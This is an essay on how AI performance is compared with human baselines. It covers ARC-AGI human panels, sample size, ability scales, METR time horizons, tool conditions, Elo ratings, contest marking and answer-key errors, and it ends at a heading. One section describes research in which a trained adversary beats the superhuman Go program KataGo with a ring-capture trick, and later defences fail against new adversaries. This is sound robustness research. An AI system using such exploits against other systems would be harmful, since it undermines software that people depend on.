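In *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong writer says they know of nobody who has scored 100 per cent alone on the 120 tasks behind the public leaderboard. The writer estimates from ARC Prize's chart that about 4.8 people solved each task, which puts the average score at 53 per cent or lower. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports higher averages. People solved 62 per cent of everything they attempted in the study, including puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. On the final collection, they solved 66 per cent if every attempt counts equally and 75 per cent if the results are grouped by task. The LessWrong writer suspects that the easier public training puzzles raise the 75 per cent figure.

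Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85 per cent, above all of these averages but below the panel's 100 per cent. Someone could therefore cite ARC Prize's table to say either that the model was better than a typical person or that it had not caught up with humans. The average is the right comparison for a claim about a typical person. The panel's score is evidence that the tasks don't require specialists, though this evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because some very hard tasks will pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, at least two will solve it about 26 per cent of the time.

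Other tests have the same gap. In *H-ARC* (2024), ten online workers tried each of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them, whereas ARC Prize's table gives an average of 64.2 per cent. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, reports that people averaged 69 per cent, but that 96 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of its tasks depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew, so a panel's score on such a task depends on who is recruited.

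ARC-AGI-3 is harder for people than the phrase "100% solvable by humans" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42 per cent, succeeded. ARC Prize also changed the standard of efficiency on each level from the second-best player to the median player, partly because one lucky choice early in a game could make the old standard almost impossible to match. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but a perfect score now requires only matching a typical tester's efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, but this does not show how it compares with the best players.

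### Building a baseline, and what goes wrong

To produce a human baseline, a tester recruits people from the chosen group, explains the tasks, pays them, and scores their answers the same way as the machine's. In one of the more careful studies, for ARC-AGI-2, 407 people worked alone at computers in a conference room after completing a survey and a software tutorial. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

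The people who turn up for a test may differ from the people the tester has in mind. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes its participants as members of the general public tested in San Diego, but only 70 per cent of those who registered came. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested 458 people at a centre in San Francisco and did not control for any particular demographic. Who turns up may matter less for puzzles, since Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background. It would matter much more for a test of medical or legal knowledge.

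How much training the human participants should get depends on the claim being made about the AI. ARC-AGI-3 gives people no instructions and only one try at each game, because it is meant to measure learning. On OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary software, the human score of 72.4 per cent comes from computer-science students who didn't know the programs. A system that matches that score is as good as a bright beginner. An office manager would want to compare it with someone who has used the software for years.

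Pay affects which tasks people try. The LessWrong writer points out that someone who has 90 minutes and gets $5 for each success earns the most by skipping the hard puzzles. The resulting average probably understates what people could do if they persisted. A flat fee instead rewards people for finishing quickly, whether or not they are right. It might be better to give everyone the same tasks, enough time to attempt them all, and pay for each correct answer.

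Small samples are common. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table includes a score from one computer-science PhD student on a hard mathematics test and a score from nine people on a test called SimpleBench. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average of n people is

1.96 × 20 ÷ √n,

which is about 13 points for nine people and 2 points for 400. Giving the same nine people more questions would measure those nine more precisely, but it wouldn't show how they differ from everyone else.

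MMLU's creators estimated its expert score of 89.8 per cent without testing anyone. Even when people do take the test, different studies can produce different baselines. Experts scored 81.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond in one study, but PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 per cent. A system that scored 75 per cent would be below expert level by the first baseline and above it by the second.

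According to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Wei and colleagues concluded in a 2025 paper that existing human baselines in AI evaluation were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons, and they recommended a checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks for much of the missing information. Under this standard, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of reference.

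Poor documentation causes confusion. ARC Prize's launch table lists a human panel score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The LessWrong writer traces that number to one person who attempted all 100 private tasks, but General-Purpose AI Policy Lab records it as the score of a committee of average humans. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder, but a reader who sees its 100 per cent beside the 98 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 could easily conclude that the newer test is slightly easier for people.

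### Finding the top 1 per cent

Random sampling works well for the middle of a group but badly for the top. If a tester draws n people at random, the chance that none of them is in the top 1 per cent is

0.99^n.

A random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the top 1 per cent, the level that Morris and colleagues call Exceptional. With 300 people the chance falls to 5 per cent, but the sample would still include only about three such people on average, which is too few to locate the 99th percentile precisely. The sample must also come from the right group. To find the top 1 per cent of tax lawyers, a tester needs to recruit hundreds of tax lawyers, which is expensive.

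Splitting the tasks among participants makes this worse. The ARC-AGI-3 study tested 458 people, so it almost certainly included someone in the top 1 per cent of the population it drew from. But most of the public games had only 10 to 15 players. With ten players, the chance that none is in the top 1 per cent at that game is about 90 per cent.

Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do, so a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. They consider requiring the system to match the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score also tends to rise as the sample grows, so that standard would be easier to meet in a small study.

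Testers can instead choose people known to be excellent. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's "top performers" include a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90 per cent on a mathematics test. This is a sensible way to find strong people, but one medallist's score on one day is weak evidence of the limit of human ability, especially if the medallist lost the other 10 per cent through careless slips.

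### Human groups on the same scale as AI models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab combined baselines like these in March 2026. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that gives every AI model a capability score and every test a difficulty score, so that models can be ranked even if they never took the same tests. The lab then added groups of people to the data as if they were models. On technical and scientific tests, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, which is higher than individual domain experts but lower than committees of experts, who scored 2.97.

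These numbers rest on only two to four human scores for most groups. They also depend on which tests are included. The lab left out eight of its 38 tests, mostly because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. When it put them back, average humans ranked above the experts. Researchers had tested ordinary people mainly on puzzles that machines found difficult, and experts mainly on difficult science, so the method rated ordinary people highly for succeeding where machines failed. It is implausible that crowd workers are more capable than physicists, so the result shows that one scale can't describe both people and machines across all these tasks.

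The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), uses four abilities instead of one. In simplified form, a test-taker's expected score is

g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is how much the test depends on that ability, d is the test's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because there are four abilities, a person can be ahead of a machine on puzzles and behind it on science.

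At the end of August 2026, the result differed from one ability to another. Models had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. The lab adds that this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, since even people with PhDs in the field averaged only 43 per cent on one chemistry test. In long tasks done with tools, the best models were just reaching skilled generalists. In abstract puzzles they had probably passed average humans but not experts. (The fourth ability, answering older question sets, is uninformative because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.)

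The human groups are still the weak part of the analysis. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a score, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Four of the ten runs also placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles.

A commenter on the first study objected that its claims couldn't be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab replied that it was comparing accuracy on specific, closed-ended tests, and that experts with limited time had scored lower on them than the leading models. Both points can be right, because the study tested professional experts on tasks other than the ones they are paid to do.

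## Setting the conditions: time, cost, tools and attempts

The experts who scored below the leading models on those tests had limited time, and some might have caught up with another hour. Extra time and money don't help people and AI equally. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in earlier tests by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AI agents often did simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets grew. Whether people or AI do better can therefore depend on the budget, even if the people and the scoring stay the same.

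### o3 and its 1,024 attempts

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, well above the crowd workers' average of about 64 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model made 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and used 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is 57 million tokens per puzzle, or very roughly 40 million words, which would take a person about four months to read nonstop. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 per puzzle for people.

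These attempts were drafts, not submissions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the standard ARC rules, which allow at most two answers per puzzle and give no credit for a near miss. Even a solver with a 1 per cent chance of being right on each independent draft is almost certain to get at least one of 1,024 right, so a tester who accepted any correct draft would mostly be rewarding the number of attempts. A system that has to choose which draft to submit must also recognize a good one. People try out and discard ideas too, and nobody counts those. It seems fair to allow people and AI systems the same number of submissions and to treat drafts as part of the cost.

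o3 didn't need the expensive run to beat the crowd workers. With six attempts per puzzle it scored 75.7 per cent, at $26 per puzzle, and about 172 times as much computation added only 12 percentage points. (The crowd workers had tried the public puzzles, on which o3 scored 82.8 and 91.5 per cent at the two settings.) So o3 was more accurate than the average crowd worker, but it cost at least five times as much as a person at the cheaper setting and about 900 times as much at the other. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which is far more practice than a crowd worker gets.

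The system that earned these scores was not for sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model with less computation available. The released version scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium, both below the crowd workers' average.

The price of good scores then fell quickly. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released version of o3 scored 2.9 per cent at $2.52 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months later, scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. That score is close to the writer's estimate of the human average, and the price is below the $5 per solved puzzle that ARC Prize paid people on top of an attendance fee. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1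 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

AI Impacts thought it was hard to infer how long a system that matches people at enormous cost would take to become affordable. For these puzzles it took about a year, but this is only one case, and an unusually favourable one, because developers were competing on this series of tests. The delay matters for definitions that include price, such as the "better and more cheaply" wording in the surveys of AI researchers.

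### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,098, and 99.9 per cent with a harness called the Provider Adapter, in a run that cost $18,817.

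The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

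OpenAI has an interest in settings that suit its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. Much of the difference between the two headline scores therefore seems to come from memory rather than puzzle-solving ability.

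Neither score is the share of games that Astra solved. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. A level can earn at most 1.15, later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. A system that finished everything but used 26 per cent more actions than the human median on every level would score about 63 per cent. A system that played efficiently but missed some of the last levels could score the same.

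The human median excludes everyone who got stuck, so the standard is stricter than it sounds. In one public game only two of 14 players reached the end, and the slower one set the baseline for the final level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. If the unpublished games are about as hard, even Astra's 62.7 per cent is better than the average tester's score, although it looks below human level.

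The Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The first is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but the second would hold machines to a condition that the human players never faced. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

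The other conditions also differed. In the human testing described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize prompted people to finish each game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. They had no scratch pad or programming tools. Astra could think for as long as its settings allowed, because the score counts only moves. ARC Prize counts moves because they show how much experience a player needs to learn the rules. So Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is good evidence that it learns these games from about as few moves as a typical person who finishes them, but it isn't evidence that Astra is as fast or as cheap.

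The 99.9 per cent run cost much more per game than ARC Prize paid a human tester. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the unpublished set contains at most 110 and the run cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. The energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. That figure is comparable only with the cost of the electricity Astra used, not with the price OpenAI charges.

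ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where the model could run code. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and a program to predict where the guards in a game would walk. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. To compare them with human results, a tester would need to give laptops to players who can program.

### Human working time as a scale

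Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed including time in the definition. In his t-AGI framework, as AISafety.info describes it, a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, such as recognizing the objects in a picture. A "1-month AGI" can do most tasks that take a month, such as developing a new app. Because the framework has a series of thresholds instead of one, a system can be human-level on short tasks but not on long ones. The framework still needs a reference group, since a repair that takes a plumber ten minutes might take an untrained person a weekend.

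METR measures something similar for software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The average time of the successful human attempts is the length of the task. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each model, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

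1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b).

H is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance at tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, however long the model itself works on them.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

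### Why 50 and 80 per cent are so far apart

At an 80 per cent success rate, the formula gives a horizon of H ÷ 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of 3 hours at 80 per cent, 38 minutes at 95 per cent and 7 minutes at 99 per cent. These figures illustrate the formula and aren't METR's measurements. The horizons differ this much because length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI. Models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If only length mattered, the rate would fall abruptly and the horizons would be nearly the same.

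Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that the main problem with these systems is reliability. This is right for work where errors are harmful or hard to notice. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a system with an 80 per cent chance at each step will finish it about 11 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance at each step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. But if someone can easily check the result and try again, 50 per cent may be enough, provided the failures are random. Another try doesn't help if the model always fails the same half of the tasks.

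Measuring very high reliability also takes many tasks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 comparable tasks without one failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, used only 228 tasks of all lengths. People fail too, so 99 per cent reliability only makes sense as a human-level standard if skilled people achieve it.

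### Long horizons and noisy numbers

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR can only locate a model's limit if the test includes enough tasks beyond it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less.

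Suppose a test has ten eight-hour tasks and no longer ones. If b is 1, a model that solves six of them has a 12-hour horizon, one that solves seven has a 19-hour horizon, and one that solves eight has a 32-hour horizon. One lucky success can therefore add many hours to the estimate. If the model solves all ten, the estimate has no upper limit.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, and finds that counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by the usual gap between individuals, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend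 is therefore less uncertain than a claim that an AI is human-level at 12-hour tasks, which depends on the horizon itself.

Fithian adds that difficulty for machines rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. It barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs faster. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

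Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's horizon tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes, and he considers the sample of human testers small and biased. "Almost nothing" seems too strong, since self-contained programming is real work and AI has improved at it a lot. But given these limits, we can't treat METR's horizon as Ngo's t, because a system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks hasn't been shown to do most 12-hour tasks, even in software.

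In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The models kept improving but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks help with the missing upper limit, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added ones, because timing enough experts on month-long projects would be extremely expensive.

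METR has also proposed a measure in money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. METR's first test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed, including time spent on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that METR considers this human figure very uncertain. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 each, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure has the advantage of including the cost of labour and experiments for both the AI and the person.

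### What people may use, and from which year

People's performance also depends on their tools, which keep changing. An accountant with a spreadsheet does more than one with a ledger, and one with an AI assistant may do more still. Anthropic's staff are a recent, though weak, example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported with another model a few months earlier.

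These figures come from interviews and informal polls, and people often misjudge their own productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. But even if the true gain were a quarter of what staff reported, a human baseline from before they had these models would badly understate what the same people can do now.

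A definition can handle this in several ways:

| What people may use | What the comparison shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | How an unaided person compares with the machine | Few professionals work this way |
| Ordinary tools of a stated year, but no AI | Whether AI can match workers as they were before it arrived | The baseline becomes less relevant to current jobs |
| Any tools on sale on the day of the test | Whether AI can match workers as they are now | The standard rises as AI improves, so old results expire |
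| The same AI system that is being tested | Whether a person still adds anything to it | A person can simply submit the AI's answer |

The last option gives people the same AI, so they can always match the quality of its work by handing it in unchanged, though this takes time. The AI could therefore outperform them on quality only if they made its work worse, which can happen, for example, when someone overrules a correct diagnosis. Most people who call a system superhuman don't mean this.

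A fixed year is usually the best choice for tracking progress, because the standard stays the same while the machines improve. At least one definition of superintelligence limits people to the technology of 2010. An employer deciding whom to hire next month needs the third option instead, and has to repeat the test whenever the tools change.

Fixing the year in a definition is easier than enforcing it in a test. ARC Prize could keep its players from using AI assistants by having them play at a testing centre, but a tester who recruits online has to trust people not to use one. Suitable people will also become harder to recruit, because programmers who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice without it. An "unaided" baseline measured in 2030 could therefore be lower than what the same kind of people achieved in 2020.

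## Scoring work that has a right answer or an opponent

After choosing the people and the conditions, a tester has to score the work. This is easiest in a game, because the result shows who did better and nobody has to judge the quality of a move. The word "superhuman" therefore has its clearest meaning in games.

### The levels of computer chess

The LessWrong wiki page *relative ability* sorts an AI's performance in one domain into levels, and dates most of them with computer chess.

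| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human opponent can't | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
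| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better still, often in ways that people don't understand | First signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nobody could do better | Draughts (checkers) in 2007 |

The page has one more level, which chess reached in about 2016, where human advice no longer improves the program's play.

The human opponent changes from a master to a strong amateur partway down the table, so the dates don't measure progress against the same level of play. "Always wins" is also a stricter standard than being better than the best humans. Deep Blue didn't meet it when it beat Kasparov, because it won only two of the six games, lost one and drew three. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so an optimal program never loses but may not win often against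 a careful person.

### Measuring the lead

Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, put a number on how far one player is ahead of another. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With no lead, each player expects half the points. A lead of 400 gives 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91 per cent of the points, and a lead of 800 gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or 99 per cent. Deep Blue took 3.5 points out of 6 from Kasparov, which corresponds to a lead of about 60, but six games are far too few to show that such a small lead is real.

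This scale has no maximum, unlike an exam. But once a program beats people in every game, those games give only a minimum for its lead. If it wins 100 games out of 100, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least about 600 points ahead, but it could be thousands ahead.

Programmers can rate programs far above the world champion by having them play each other and adding up the rating leads. If program A is 800 points ahead of the champion, and program B scores 91 per cent against A, then B is 400 points ahead of A and 1,200 ahead of the champion, and should score 99.9 per cent against the champion. Adding leads works only if a single rating describes how well each player does against everyone.

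### The Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, that assumption can fail badly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a publicly available program, plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary started with random play and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose neural network it could query to predict KataGo's next move. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

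The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

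Apart from this trick, the adversary plays poorly, and amateurs beat it. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3 per cent score against KataGo puts it about 620 points ahead. But KataGo is far ahead of professionals, who are far ahead of the amateurs who beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can fit all these results.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

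The obvious defence is to train KataGo on the attack. Its developer began this in December 2022, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again on a version of KataGo from December 2023, and a new adversary won 65 per cent of games at the same setting. The new adversary's win rate fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the same research.

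Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. This program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games. These defences made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

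Losing repeatedly to the same trick counts against KataGo because learning from defeats is part of playing well. A person who kept losing this way would start watching for the trick, but KataGo doesn't learn from one game to the next. Amateurs find these positions easy to handle once someone has explained them. The test may still seem unfair, since no champion has to face an opponent who has practised for months against a frozen copy of them.

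KataGo is superhuman if measured by its average result against people who play normally, but not if it has to beat everyone, including people who have studied its weaknesses. Average performance is enough for a Go student who wants a strong practice partner, but a bank whose software faces determined attackers has to care about the worst case. A claim of superhuman performance should therefore specify whether opponents can prepare.

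### Contests, and who marked them

Exams are scored with a marking scheme instead of against an opponent. Programming contests mark entries by running them on hidden test data. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and would have come first. In July 2026, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an OpenAI system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division, while the best human scored 4,300. OpenAI sponsored the event, but automatic marking leaves a sponsor little room to favour its own entry.

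Even with automatic marking, it matters who ran the test. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best contestant scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). This would be a clear win over the best human in the contest, but the AI's score comes from its own developers.

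At the International Mathematical Olympiad, people mark written proofs. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, when five human contestants got full marks. In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks for their systems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks and that, according to Xiaohongshu, the AI solutions went to the organisers for grading.

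The investor Deedy Das said that four more models got full marks when he gave them the problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude marked those answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made one of the four models, so these scores are much weaker evidence than marks from the olympiad's own graders.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI runs the test and checks answers automatically. OpenAI supports the project and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. However, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 per cent of those 28 problems and 50 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, for an overall score of 31 per cent. If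 access to the solutions had helped, we would expect the opposite pattern. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the test.

### What full marks can't show

A test is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the systems taking it. Full marks at the 2026 mathematics olympiad gave an AI the same score as seven teenagers, but they can't show how far ahead of them it is. Suppose one solver has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of the six problems, and another has a 99.9 per cent chance. The first will get all six right about 53 per cent of the time, and the second about 99 per cent. One perfect paper hardly distinguishes them, although the first solver makes a hundred times as many mistakes.

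Even when no human gets full marks, a perfect score shows only the minimum size of the AI's lead. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in AtCoder's algorithm division, including two that no human finalist solved, but it might also have solved a harder sixth problem if there had been one. Solving time gives a little more information. The system took about three hours on one problem, though it had usually finished entire earlier contests in under an hour, so this contest was at least hard enough to slow it down.

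AtCoder's heuristic division has no maximum score, because contestants keep improving their solutions to an open-ended problem. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model. OpenAI won easily in 2026, and Dębiak told Understanding AI (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score. He stressed that this was hard to predict. Still, a gap measured in extra working days is easier to interpret than a lead in contest points.

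### When the answer key is wrong

Most of the marks that a very strong system loses may be due to mistakes in the test. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers, together 42 per cent of the original set. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Marking software can be wrong too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a faulty grader rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models.

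Suppose that a share e of the answers in the key are wrong. A solver who is right on a share q of all questions, and who gives the key's wrong answer on a share m of the faulty ones, will score about

(1 − e) × q + e × m.

If 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong, an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time and never repeats the key's errors scores 94 per cent. A human expert who is right 90 per cent of the time scores 85.5 per cent. The expert makes ten times as many mistakes as the AI but is marked wrong less than two and a half times as often.

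A better expert might be right 97 per cent of the time on sound questions but share 60 per cent of the key's errors, perhaps because the expert and the question writers learned from the same textbook. This expert would score 95 per cent and would even rank above the more accurate AI. A score well above 95 per cent on this test would be suspicious, because a solver could reach it only by repeating some of the key's errors.

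Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The old scores are therefore still useful for comparing models with each other, but a model that scored below a fixed human level before the corrections may now score above it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

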